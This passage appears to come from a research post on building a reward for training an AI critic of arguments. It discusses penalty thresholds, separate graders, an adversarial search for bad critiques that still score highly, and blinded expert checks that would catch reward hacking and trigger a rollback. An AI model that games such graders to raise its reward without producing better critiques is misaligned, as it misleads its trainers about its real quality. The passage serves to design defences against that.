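D scored 0.6 on the original checklist, partly for disputing the right claim. Here it gets nothing until it gives an argument.

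The penalty still leaves some incentive to write trivial truths, which earn 0 without any risk. Suppose a serious objection refutes the position with probability *p* and otherwise earns nothing and incurs the penalty. It is worth attempting only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

With a penalty of 0.25, the objection has to succeed more than 20% of the time. With a penalty of 0.1, about 9% is enough. A trainer could start with the smaller penalty and raise it as the critic improves.

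One grader could score centrality and strength, given the position and some example critiques that experts have rated. A separate grader could check for false claims, with access to the full text when the position is a paper. Before training, an attacker like RubricArmor's could search for bad critiques that get high scores. Experts would then rate these critiques, and the trainer would add them to the first grader's examples.

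The expert ratings during training would serve only as a test. At regular intervals, experts would rate a mix of critiques of unused positions from the current critic and an earlier version, without knowing which version wrote each one. If the reward had risen and the experts' ratings had not, the trainer would stop and return to the earlier version. With 50 critiques from each version, a check would take roughly 8 to 25 hours at the pace of LMCA's raters. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of 0.06, so one check could detect a large decline but not a small one.

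This reward would still depend on the grader's ability to follow an argument. If Opus 4 scored the failed objection to Aunt Dahlia's first premise as it did before, the product would be 0.9 and there would be no penalty. The experts would notice the mistake only if their sample included critiques of that kind.
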